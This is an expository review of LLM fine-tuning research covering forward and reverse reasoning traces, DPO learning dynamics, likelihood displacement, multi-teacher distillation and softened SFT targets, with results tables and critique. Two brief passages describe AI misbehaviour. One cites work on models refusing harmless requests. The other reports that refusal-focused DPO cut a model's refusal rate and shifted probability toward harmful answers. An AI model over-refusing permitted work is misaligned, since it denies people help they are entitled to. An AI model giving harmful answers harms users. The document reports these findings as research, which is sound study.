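They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on s1k, on r1k or on all 2,000 examples. For the two smaller models, they also made a size-matched mixture of 500 forward problems and their 500 inverses. Training used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a smaller set of added ones, and made ten passes over each dataset. The tests were AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), MATH-500 (500 problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). These are the percentages of correct answers:

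| Model | Training data | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Forward | 3.3 | 45.2 | 29.3 | 25.9 |
| 3B | Reverse | 6.7 | 43.4 | 32.2 | 27.5 |
| 3B | Mixture, 1,000 examples | 0.0 | 43.6 | 29.8 | 24.5 |
| 3B | Mixture, 2,000 examples | 0.0 | 43.0 | 26.2 | 23.1 |
| 7B | Forward | 16.7 | 77.0 | 34.0 | 42.6 |
| 7B | Reverse | 20.0 | 77.4 | 42.4 | 46.6 |
| 7B | Mixture, 1,000 examples | 13.3 | 71.8 | 35.8 | 40.3 |
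| 7B | Mixture, 2,000 examples | 6.7 | 56.0 | 31.8 | 31.5 |
| 14B | Forward | 20.0 | 83.2 | 48.4 | 50.6 |
| 14B | Reverse | 33.3 | 86.0 | 53.0 | 57.4 |
| 14B | Mixture, 2,000 examples | 30.0 | 81.6 | 49.1 | 53.6 |

### How much of the loss comes from mixing

The 7B model trained on the full mixture averages 11.1 points less than the one trained on forward data alone and 15.1 less than the one trained on reverse data alone. Deng and colleagues conclude that the two directions of reasoning interfere. The drop is too large to be explained by chance on a few test questions, because most of it comes from MATH-500, where the model trained on the mixture solves 105 fewer problems than the one trained on forward data.

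However, the size-matched mixture scores only 2.3 points below forward data, even though it has the same proportions of the two directions as the full mixture and so any disagreement between them is just as common. The score drops another 8.8 points when the mixture grows from 1,000 to 2,000 examples, which also doubles the number of training updates. Interference may build up over a longer run, as Deng and colleagues suggest, but so may other kinds of damage. A model trained on 2,000 forward problems would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. It also doesn't give scores for the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the 7B model learned less from the mixture or lost some ability it already had.

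At 14B, by contrast, the mixture beats forward data by 3 points on average and lands almost exactly halfway between the two single-direction models, as expected if each half of the data contributed its own effect without interference. The lead over forward data is fragile because it comes from solving nine AIME problems instead of six, and each problem adds 3.3 points to the AIME score and 1.1 to the average. The mixture scores 1.6 points lower than forward data on MATH-500 and 0.7 points higher on GPQA.

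The advantage of reverse data over forward data is also uneven. At 7B, about 70% of the 4-point gain comes from GPQA, and at 14B, about two thirds of the 6.8-point gain comes from solving four more AIME problems. Reverse data have the higher average at all three sizes, so r1k may well be the better training set, but the direction of reasoning may not be the reason. Inverting a problem can also change its difficulty and the length of its trace, and no experiment held these constant.

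Deng and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is unknown how much these scores would vary with the random seed. The 2.3-point gap for the size-matched mixture is not much larger than the effect of replacing DeepSeek-R1's traces with Gemini's, which lowered the average by 1.2 points at 7B and 1.7 at 14B.

No replication appears to have been published. Chen, Wang and colleagues also train on forward and backward reasoning together in *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, and they present the combination as an improvement. Their method adds its own learning objectives as well as extra data, so it isn't the same experiment, but it is evidence against a general rule that training on both directions together hurts the model.

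### How one example changes the answer to another

To explain their results, Deng and colleagues turn to a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It estimates how one training step on a prompt $q$ with target $y$ changes the model's predictions for another prompt $q'$. For a single token, the formula is

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid q') \approx -\eta\, A(q')\, K(q', q)\, G(q, y)$$

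The left side is a list of changes in log-probability, one for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The other terms describe the step from right to left:

- $G(q,y)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. In SFT it equals $\pi(\cdot \mid q) - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other. If the target has probability 0.3, its entry is $-0.7$, so the step raises its score, and all other entries are positive, so their scores fall.
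- $K(q',q)$ is a $V \times V$ matrix that carries these changes over to the other prompt. It multiplies the derivatives of the scores for $q'$ with respect to the parameters by the same derivatives for $q$. Large entries mean that the two prompts depend on the same parameters in similar ways. Its technical name is the empirical neural tangent kernel.
- $A(q') = I - \mathbf{1}\pi(\cdot \mid q')^\top$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average change, weighted by probability, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

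This formula is a more detailed version of the inner product between two gradients. A training step on the forward gas problem can raise the probability of the same words after the reverse problem, by an amount that depends on $K$. For longer responses, the words already written count as part of the prompt, and the effects of all the target tokens add up. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, using only the first token of each response to keep the calculation manageable.

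Ren and Sutherland checked the predictions on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During SFT, the target response became steadily more likely. Rephrasings of it became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, as the model concentrated its probability on the exact text. But the probability of the correct answer to a different training question kept rising, even though the model never saw that answer paired with the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may cause some hallucinations, because a model can reuse part of an answer it learned for another question.

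### Measuring whether the model separates the two directions

Deng and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to see what happens inside the mixture. They took the 50 shortest examples in s1k and their 50 inverses, and trained separate models on the forward set, the reverse set and both. For each question, they measured the average log-probability per token of its own response $y^+$ and of the response to its inverse $y^-$, counting at most 1,000 tokens of each:

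$$\ell(y \mid q) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{|y|}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\ell(y_i^+ \mid q_i) - \ell(y_i^- \mid q_i)\Big]$$

Here $\ell(y \mid q)$ is the average for one response, $|y|$ is the number of tokens counted in it, and $N$ is the number of questions. SFT on a single direction left a clear gap between the two responses. After SFT on both directions, the margin $\Delta$ was only 0.05 to 0.1. Training on the mixture raised the probability of the wrong response more than single-direction training did, and it left the right response less likely. Deng and colleagues infer that the mixed data weakened the model's ability to tell the directions apart.

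The small margin is less worrying because it accumulates over the length of a response. A difference of 0.05 to 0.1 in log-probability makes each token of the right response about 5 to 11% more likely than a token of the wrong one. Over 1,000 tokens, the difference adds up to between 50 and 100, which makes the right response at least $e^{50}$ times as likely as the wrong one.

The reason for such a small average is easier to see after regrouping the terms. In the mixed test, every response appears once with its own question and once with the inverse question. Let the subscripts $f$ and $r$ mark the forward and reverse versions. For one pair of problems,

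$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\ell(y_f \mid q_f) - \ell(y_f \mid q_r) + \ell(y_r \mid q_r) - \ell(y_r \mid q_f)\Big]$$

So the margin measures how much the right question helps the model predict each response. In a long trace, the question may help only at the start, because after that the opening sentences already reveal which problem the trace is solving. If the right question raises the log-probability of each of the first 20 tokens by 3 and makes no difference after that, the average over 1,000 tokens is 0.06. This is within the range Deng and colleagues found, but the model would have little trouble choosing the right response.

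Comparing this margin with those of the single-direction models is also misleading. A model trained only on forward problems has never seen the reverse responses, so it assigns them much lower probability, whereas the mixed model is trained on both. Ren and Sutherland found that SFT raises the probability of other training questions' answers even when the data contains no reversed problems. A fair control would therefore train on 100 unrelated forward problems and score each question with another problem's answer. If the margin were just as narrow, the direction of reasoning would not be the cause.

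### The preference stage

Deng and colleagues next tried to restore the distinction with DPO. For each forward question, they marked the forward response as better and the response to the inverse question as worse. For each reverse question, they did the opposite. They trained for up to 200 steps, starting from the fine-tuned models, and in a separate experiment skipped SFT altogether. These are the average scores:

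| Starting model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT on forward data | 42.6 | 40.3 |
| 7B, SFT on reverse data | 46.6 | 43.8 |
| 7B, SFT on the full mixture | 31.5 | 38.6 |
| 14B, SFT on the full mixture | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| 7B, no SFT | not reported | 34.5 |
| 14B, no SFT | not reported | 44.1 |

DPO recovered 7.1 points for the 7B model trained on the mixture, with gains on all three tests. That still left it 4 points below SFT alone on forward data and 8 below SFT alone on reverse data. At 14B, the gain of 2.3 points came entirely from AIME, where the model solved 12 problems instead of 9. Its MATH-500 score fell by 0.4 points and its GPQA score by 2.7, so the evidence for a recovery at that size is weak.

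The models that had trained on one direction got worse after DPO. This result is doubtful for the forward model, because its three scores after DPO (13.3, 71.8 and 35.9) are almost identical to those of the size-matched mixture before DPO (13.3, 71.8 and 35.8). The results table also marks the forward model's GPQA score as a decrease, although it is higher than the 34.0 reported after SFT. The near match between the two sets of scores could be a coincidence or a copying error. The choice of $\beta$ may also have favoured the mixture. Deng and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.8 and chose 0.6 because it gave the largest improvement on mixed data.

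Skipping SFT lowered scores by 4.1 points at 7B and 11.8 at 14B compared with running both stages. Deng and colleagues take this as confirmation that SFT provides a stable starting point. At 7B, though, DPO alone scored 3 points higher than SFT alone on the mixture, so the SFT stage was useful only in combination with DPO.

The preference pairs also have misleading labels, because the worse response answers a different question instead of solving the given one backward. If the prompt asks for four integers, the model learns to prefer a response that finds them over one that finds an equation. Any reader would make the same choice, unlike with pairs on which annotators disagree. DPO on these pairs teaches the model to answer the question it was asked. That may help after a damaging SFT stage, but it provides little evidence about whether forward and backward reasoning conflict. A direct test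 would compare two correct solutions to the same question, one working forward from the premises and the other backward from the goal.

### Where the probability goes

Deng and colleagues also report that DPO suppresses the less preferred reasoning by moving probability towards irrelevant outputs. They tracked only the two responses in each pair, so their measurements don't show this directly, but other experiments support the idea.

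When Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on responses written by humans or other models, the preferred response eventually became less likely, as did the rejected one and every other response they tracked. To find out where the probability had gone, they tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from $-113$ to $-63$ over eight passes through the data, a larger increase than SFT had produced for the preferred response itself (from $-130$ to $-90$).

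They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose training pushes down one token, $r$, and $p_i$ is the current probability of token $i$. The push is an SFT step with its sign reversed, so it changes the score of every other token by $s\,p_i$ and the score of $r$ by $s\,(p_r - 1)$, where $s$ is the size of the step. The new probabilities are

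$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{s p_i}}{Z} \;\; (i \neq r), \qquad p_r' = \frac{p_r\, e^{s(p_r - 1)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes them add up to one. A token that was already likely gets a larger boost than an unlikely one. With four tokens and $s = 1$, the effect depends heavily on which token training pushes down:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
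| B | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Lowering the probability of D, which was already low, frees less than 0.01. But A gains 0.09, nearly all of it from B and C, which training did not target. B therefore becomes less likely even if it is the start of a good answer. Lowering the probability of A instead spreads the freed probability over all the other tokens.

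Ren and Sutherland prove, for a simple classifier, that the rejected option always loses probability and the most likely other option always gains it. When the model is already confident, the remaining options tend to lose probability too. The most likely token may not belong to a good response, and they suggest this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. They also found a stronger effect when SFT had run longer before DPO, because longer SFT concentrates the model's probability on fewer responses.

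The calculation above leaves out the preferred response, whose probability DPO also raises. Where both responses follow the same text, the effects of raising one and lowering the other largely cancel for every other token, so in this simple model only the scores of the preferred and rejected tokens change. The effects stop cancelling once the responses diverge, because each later token then follows different words. Forward and reverse traces probably diverge within the first sentence.

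### Preferred responses that become less likely

The preferred response can lose probability even when both responses are a single token. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as any fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the preference loss also falls. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In other cases the change was harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

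The cause lies in the model's internal representation of the text, which Ren and Sutherland's simple classifier keeps fixed. A model scores each token by taking the inner product of this representation with a vector for the token, its unembedding. Training on a preference pair moves the representation in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$, the difference between the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. This changes the score of any token $v$ in proportion to

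$$\langle W_v,\; W_{+} - W_{-} \rangle$$

Suppose each unembedding is a single number, with 2 for "Yes", $-2$ for "No" and $-3$ for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is $-2 - (-3) = 1$. The score of "Yes" then rises by 2 units, while the scores of "No" and "Never" fall by 2 and 3 units. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the unembeddings themselves, which can help the preferred token, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

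For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the model considers the two responses. If $H_{+}$ and $H_{-}$ are the sums of its internal representations over the tokens of each response, their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_{+}, H_{-} \rangle - \lVert H_{+} \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred response. Researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Groups with higher scores always had larger falls, and in groups with low scores the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits between the two texts in a pair did not predict the falls.

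Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to promote a very similar one, and probability moved to harmful answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but increased refusals by less.

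Their theory predicts that a preferred response loses more probability if it also appears as the rejected response to another prompt. In the forward and reverse pairs that Deng and colleagues built, every trace is the preferred response to one question and the rejected response to its inverse. Whenever the model carries over what it learns from one question to the other, DPO pushes the probability of the same text both up and down. The conflict at this stage may therefore come largely from the way the pairs were built, though nobody has measured CHES scores or displacement on that dataset.

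### Ways to reduce the effect

If unlikely rejected responses cause the most squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then DPO as usual. Before DPO, the resulting model won about 47% of comparisons with a model trained only on preferred responses. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% as judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% as judged by Claude 3 Haiku. Other responses also lost probability more slowly.

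SFT on the full forward and reverse mixture does something similar, since it includes the responses that DPO later rejects, although it pairs them with their own questions. A model trained on only one direction has not been trained on half of those responses. This may explain why DPO helped only the models trained on the mixture. However, the 7B model among them also started with the lowest score and had the most to recover.

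Using the model's own samples as rejected responses has a similar advantage. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that on-policy DPO often works better partly because its rejected responses tend to come from regions where the model is confident. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, finds the squeezing effect with "easy negatives". These are rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push on the rejected response can remain large and noisy. An answer to a different question would probably be an easy negative for a model that had learned to read the question properly.

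Later researchers have also changed the training method itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where lowering a response's probability makes errors grow quickly. It applies an existing technique that steers training away from such regions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) instead reduces how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected response.

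That work also reviews another reason for falling probabilities, unrelated to squeezing. If SFT has already matched the distribution of preferred responses, their average log-probability is as high as it can be, by the same calculation that gave 0.7 and 0.3 for contradictory demonstrations. Any later change to the model's distribution must lower that average by the KL divergence between the old model and the new one. A modest fall during DPO therefore does not prove that something has gone wrong.

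Removing the downward push on rejected responses entirely could make a model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO loss and measured how each moved the model. The half that raises preferred responses accounted for most of the effect on prompts like those in the training data. On unfamiliar prompts, the half that lowers rejected responses at first worked against the intended result but contributed to it later in training, and this half may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than SFT.

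## Reasoning traces from several teachers

DeepSeek-R1 wrote every trace in the forward and reverse mixture. Many developers instead pool traces from several teachers, because different models are good at different subjects. In *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) add that a student with one teacher inherits that teacher's weaknesses. Pooling also supplies more traces and, developers hope, more varied ways to solve a problem. But two teachers can solve the same problem correctly and still write very different traces, and SFT trains the student to reproduce both.

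### One teacher against several

Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, tested pooling while developing a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They expected several teachers to make the data more diverse and help the model generalise. But when they mixed teachers across domains such as mathematics and code, the student had higher output entropy, meaning it was less certain what to write next, and scored lower than a student trained on the best single teacher. They hypothesise that the teachers' reasoning styles conflicted and made the data inconsistent. They give no table of scores for the comparison, so the size of the loss is unknown.

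A simpler explanation for part of the drop from mixing teachers is that one teacher's traces produce weaker students. Suppose students of teacher A score 80 and students of teacher B score 70. Replacing half of A's traces with B's would probably give a score of about 75, 5 points below using A alone, even if the two teachers wrote in the same style.

The higher entropy is also ambiguous. If each teacher supplies half of the traces for a prompt, the entropy of the ideal student over complete traces is

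$$H_{\text{mix}} = \tfrac{1}{2}H_A + \tfrac{1}{2}H_B + I, \qquad 0 \le I \le \log 2$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the entropies of the two teachers and $I$ measures how much a trace reveals about which of them wrote it. The extra uncertainty is therefore at most 0.69 nats for the whole trace. Spread over 10,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0001 nats per token. A noticeable rise must have another cause. One of the teachers may write less predictable text, or the student may lose track of which teacher it is imitating and hesitate between them at many points. Only the second possibility would support the idea of a style clash.

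Variety alone did not hurt the student. Chaabane and colleagues also compared 4, 8 and 12 solutions per problem, and 12 worked best, especially on hard problems, even though the same probability has to be split among more targets. Including incorrect solutions brought only marginal gains on the hardest problems and made the training signal slightly noisier in some easier cases.

### Building one trace from several teachers

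Several teachers can help when a developer chooses carefully among their outputs. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, had three teachers write each trace together. The teachers were QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and R1-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The method, CoRD, repeats three operations until the trace is complete:

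1. Each teacher reads the partial trace and proposes the next step. A heading at the start of every step keeps the divisions consistent across teachers.
2. A scoring model, also QwQ-32B, measures how likely each proposal makes the known correct answer.
3. The procedure keeps the four partial traces with the highest scores. With three teachers extending four traces, it chooses from 12 proposals each time.

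If the correct answer $a$ has $M$ tokens, the score of a partial trace $\tau$ is

$$S(\tau) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\log p(a \mid q, \tau)\right)$$

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Keeping four traces instead of one protects steps that look unpromising at first but lead to a good solution later.

Yun and colleagues compared CoRD with a method that collects complete traces and keeps the one with the highest score for each problem. They ran both methods with the three teachers and with QwQ-32B alone, sampled at three temperatures. The training set had 817 mathematics problems, and the students were R1-Qwen models of three sizes. These are their average scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

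| Training traces | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 59.4 | 62.7 |
| Best complete trace, QwQ only | 48.0 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Best complete trace, three teachers | 49.4 | 61.4 | 68.6 |
| CoRD, QwQ only | 50.7 | 66.5 | 70.1 |
| CoRD, three teachers | 53.2 | 68.6 | 74.9 |

Using three teachers instead of one added between 2 and 5 points at every student size with CoRD, but had no consistent effect with complete traces. The 32B student trained with CoRD on three teachers outscored all of them on both tests. Each comparison used the same number of traces, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gain.

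A trace from CoRD can switch teachers at any step, so mixing styles doesn't always hurt the student. CoRD may also reduce the clash between styles, since each teacher continues text that the others wrote and all use the same headings. When Yun and colleagues divided the traces at line breaks instead, the 32B student scored about 3 points lower on each test.

But CoRD's success may also be partly due to the choice of student. R1-Qwen-32B was both one of the three teachers and the largest student, so when it was the student, its training data included its own writing. It also gained more than the other students from having three teachers.

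Yun and colleagues also trained the 32B student on complete traces chosen at random, about a fifth of which ended in a wrong answer. The student averaged 65.5, nearly 3 points above its score without training, although it got worse on AIME 2024. Without a student trained on randomly chosen traces from one teacher for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the differences between teachers did any harm.

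### Weighting the teachers

Cui and colleagues keep every teacher's trace but vary how much each one counts. For each problem, their method, COMPACT, gives teacher $k$ a weight $\alpha_k$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, \mathcal{L}_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is mainly the SFT loss on that teacher's trace, $s_k$ is its total score, and $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With four teachers scoring 1, 0, 0 and $-1$ and $T = 1$, the weights are about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07.

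The total combines three measurements, all made with the student itself:

- Consensus is higher when the student's internal representation of a trace resembles its representations of the other teachers' traces.
- Adaptability is higher when reading the trace makes the student more confident in the correct answer, particularly at words such as "therefore".
- Difficulty is the student's average negative log-probability per token of the trace, and it counts against the teacher.

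These weights replace the frequencies that ordinary SFT would match, so the traces still conflict, but some count more than others in training. The method recomputes the weights as the student learns. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the weights first favoured Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, and later shifted towards the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

Using COMPACT with about 200 problems, Cui and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 77.2 to 82.7 on MATH-500 and from 30.3 to 46.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. COMPACT also scored higher than most of the other methods they tested, but they trained each of those in its original setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several teachers.

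Their tests on the 1.5B student are more informative. Removing the consensus score lowered results by 4.6% on mathematics and 5.5% on other subjects, in relative terms. Removing the difficulty score lowered them by 2.8% and 8.6%. Agreement among teachers therefore mattered more for mathematics, the subject being taught, and closeness to the student mattered more for other subjects. But the consensus score can also filter out mistakes, so its benefit doesn't prove that differences in style are harmful. An unweighted average of the teachers still improved on the untrained student.

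### Distance from the student

The difficulty score reflects a rival explanation for the losses. A student already has habits from its earlier training, and a trace that it would rarely write forces large changes to parameters that it also uses for other tasks. In that case, a single teacher can do the damage, and disagreement between teachers is not the cause. Researchers usually measure the distance with perplexity:

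$$\text{PPL}(y \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \pi_0(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the student before fine-tuning and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the trace. A perplexity of 2 means the student is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested how the source of the training text affects what a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on new competition mathematics, using answers without reasoning, traces from GPT-4o, or traces from a copy of the same model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They also tried a mixture in which half the examples had reasoning, apparently from GPT-4o, and half had none. All the prompts used one template, so nothing told the model which style to use.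 These are the 7B model's scores on the new problems and on three tests of existing skills, the last of which, IFEval, measures how well it follows instructions:

| Training data | New problems | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 90.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| Answers only | 30.3 | 21.8 | 26.4 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o traces | 45.0 | 85.8 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| Half with reasoning, half without | 40.6 | 72.7 | 54.2 | 73.3 |
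| Traces from the reinforced copy | 53.4 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 80.0 |

GPT-4o's traces and the reinforced copy's traces each come from one source, so neither dataset contains disagreement between teachers. Yet training on GPT-4o's traces lowered the model's IFEval score by 16 points, while training on the copy's traces lowered it by less than 1. The copy's traces also had lower perplexity under the original model.

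At 7B, the model trained on the mixture scored 7 to 18 points lower than the one trained on the copy's traces. At 3B, it scored about 4 to 5 points lower on the mathematics tests and the same on IFEval. Zhang and colleagues conclude that varied styles do not prevent forgetting, and that the data should match the model's own distribution.

On all four tests and at both sizes, the mixture scored above the midpoint between answers only and GPT-4o traces, so these results don't show that the two styles damaged each other. On GSM8K at 7B, for instance, the midpoint is 53.8 and the mixture reached 72.7. But in a parallel experiment with models that also take images, the 7B model's accuracy at locating objects fell from 90.0 to 52.5 after training on GPT-4o traces, to 32.9 after answers only, and to 26.5 after the mixture. Conflict may have added to the damage there, since the mixture did worse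 than either style alone.

GPT-4o's traces may also have been worse as explanations, because Zhang and colleagues gave it each correct answer and asked for a short sketch leading to it, rather than having it solve the problem. Another experiment helps separate quality from familiarity. They taught the image models to reassemble a picture from nine shuffled tiles. After brief reinforcement learning, when the 3B model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, they collected its reasoning and attached the correct answers. Most of this reasoning can't have been sound. Still, the original 3B model solved 84% of puzzles after training on it, against 70% with GPT-4o's traces, and scored 84.5 instead of 74.2 at locating objects, a skill it already had. Familiar wording seems to have protected that skill even when the reasoning was poor.

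Zhang and colleagues explain this with a symmetry in Ren and Sutherland's formula. A small training step on one text changes the log-probability of a second text by about as much as a step on the second would change the first. So if learning the old material made a trace more likely, learning the trace should also make the old material more likely. This reasoning depends on the relationship between the two texts staying much the same from pretraining to fine-tuning, which is plausible for a short run but not guaranteed. Familiar text also changes the model less, because tokens that are already likely have smaller gradients.

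### Keeping the student's style

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tried to transfer a teacher's reasoning without its style. Their student was Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to write reasoning traces, and their teacher was GPT-OSS-120B. In their method, TESSY, the two models take turns writing each trace:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, typically starting with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see".
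2. A small classifier finds where the connecting phrases end and the problem-solving begins, and the procedure discards everything after that point.
3. The teacher continues with the reasoning, and another classifier cuts its text where the next connecting phrase begins.
4. When the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer.

The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens. Huang and colleagues trained the student on 80,000 programming examples and compared several ways of producing the responses:

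| Training data | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Best of the student's own attempts | 54.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Teacher's traces | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Half teacher's, half student's | 45.5 | 22.0 | 11.9 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The pattern was similar in science. After separate training on 3,000 science questions, with only correct responses kept, TESSY raised the student's GPQA-Diamond score by 2.72 points, while the teacher's traces lowered it by 5.11. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so these changes correspond to about 5 and 10 questions.

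Training on traces from one teacher was enough to cause a large drop in performance. Mixing complete traces from both models scored about 2 points below the midpoint of the scores from training on each source alone, including on a fourth coding test, so disagreement between the models may have added a little to the drop. But disagreement can't explain most of it, and TESSY did best even though it combines two models within every trace.

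TESSY changes the length of traces as well as their style. Its traces were on average about 7,600 tokens shorter than the teacher's. On OJBench, the TESSY procedure itself beat GPT-OSS by 11 points when both had a limit of 40,000 tokens, but GPT-OSS was slightly ahead with a limit of 64,000. The students were tested with the 40,000-token limit, so a student that learned to write long traces could have reached it before finishing.

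Putting the reasoning in the student's own words isn't enough either. In another comparison, Huang and colleagues showed the student, Qwen3-8B, the teacher's answer and had it write the reasoning and response itself. Training on this text lowered its OJBench score from 18.8 to 14.2. Because the student had seen the answer, it may have written reasoning it wouldn't produce when solving the problem unaided.

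A simple measure of similarity based on word frequencies also doesn't predict the damage. DeepSeek-R1's responses were about as similar to the student's (0.846) as GPT-OSS's were (0.849), but TESSY's advantage over the teacher's own traces was 3.45 points with DeepSeek-R1 and 16.79 with GPT-OSS.

The effect also depends on how much existing ability the student could lose. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved from 5.8 to 11.4 on OJBench when trained on GPT-OSS's traces alone, and so did the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained as a reasoning model. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B did worse because its earlier training was more thorough. Falcon-H1R also started from a base model, so distance from the student may explain less of its result.

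The two explanations overlap, because the student's earlier training data is effectively another source. Huang and colleagues marked the teacher's data with a separate system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's request, and used the same prompt during testing. This recovered 5.28 points on OJBench and 2.55 on LiveCodeBench-Pro. (Their text swaps the two figures, but that doesn't match their scores.) The prompt probably helped the student keep its new behavior separate from its old behavior, even though the new data came from only one teacher. Some methods avoid the distance by having the student write everything and using teachers only to score it.

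### Softer targets

Developers can also leave the traces alone and change how SFT uses them. Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of every demonstrated token towards 1, however unlikely the student found it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoFT*, replace that target with a minimum probability $\tau$. If $\pi_0(y_t)$ is the original model's probability for the demonstrated token, the new target distribution $q_t$ is

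$$q_t(y_t) = \max\{\pi_0(y_t),\, \tau\}, \qquad q_t(v) = \pi_0(v)\,\frac{1 - q_t(y_t)}{1 - \pi_0(y_t)} \quad (v \neq y_t)$$

This is the smallest change to the original distribution, in KL divergence, that gives the demonstrated token at least probability $\tau$. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the teacher chose the first. With $\tau = 0.7$, the target becomes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the second token remains twice as likely as the third. Ordinary SFT would aim for 1, 0 and 0. If the original model already gave the demonstrated token at least 0.7, the target would be the original distribution.

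SoFT sets $\tau$ separately for each trace so that the targets close a fixed fraction of the total gap between the original probabilities and 1. For example, a trace might have three tokens with original probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.5. To close 30% of that, the targets must add 0.45. Setting $\tau = 0.525$ adds 0.425 to the first token, 0.025 to the second and nothing to the third. Jing and colleagues choose the fraction for each domain using validation data.

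They tested the method on traces from several teachers and domains. For the two Qwen2.5 models, the data consisted of 36,000 traces divided equally among mathematics, code, science and general questions. For Qwen3-8B, it consisted of 8,252 traces of tasks such as customer service and web search. Each overall score is the geometric mean of eight tests:

| Model | Before training | SFT | SoFT | Baselines below the untrained model |
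|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.8 | 53.5 | 54.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.1 | 31.6 | 36.9 | 2 of 6 |

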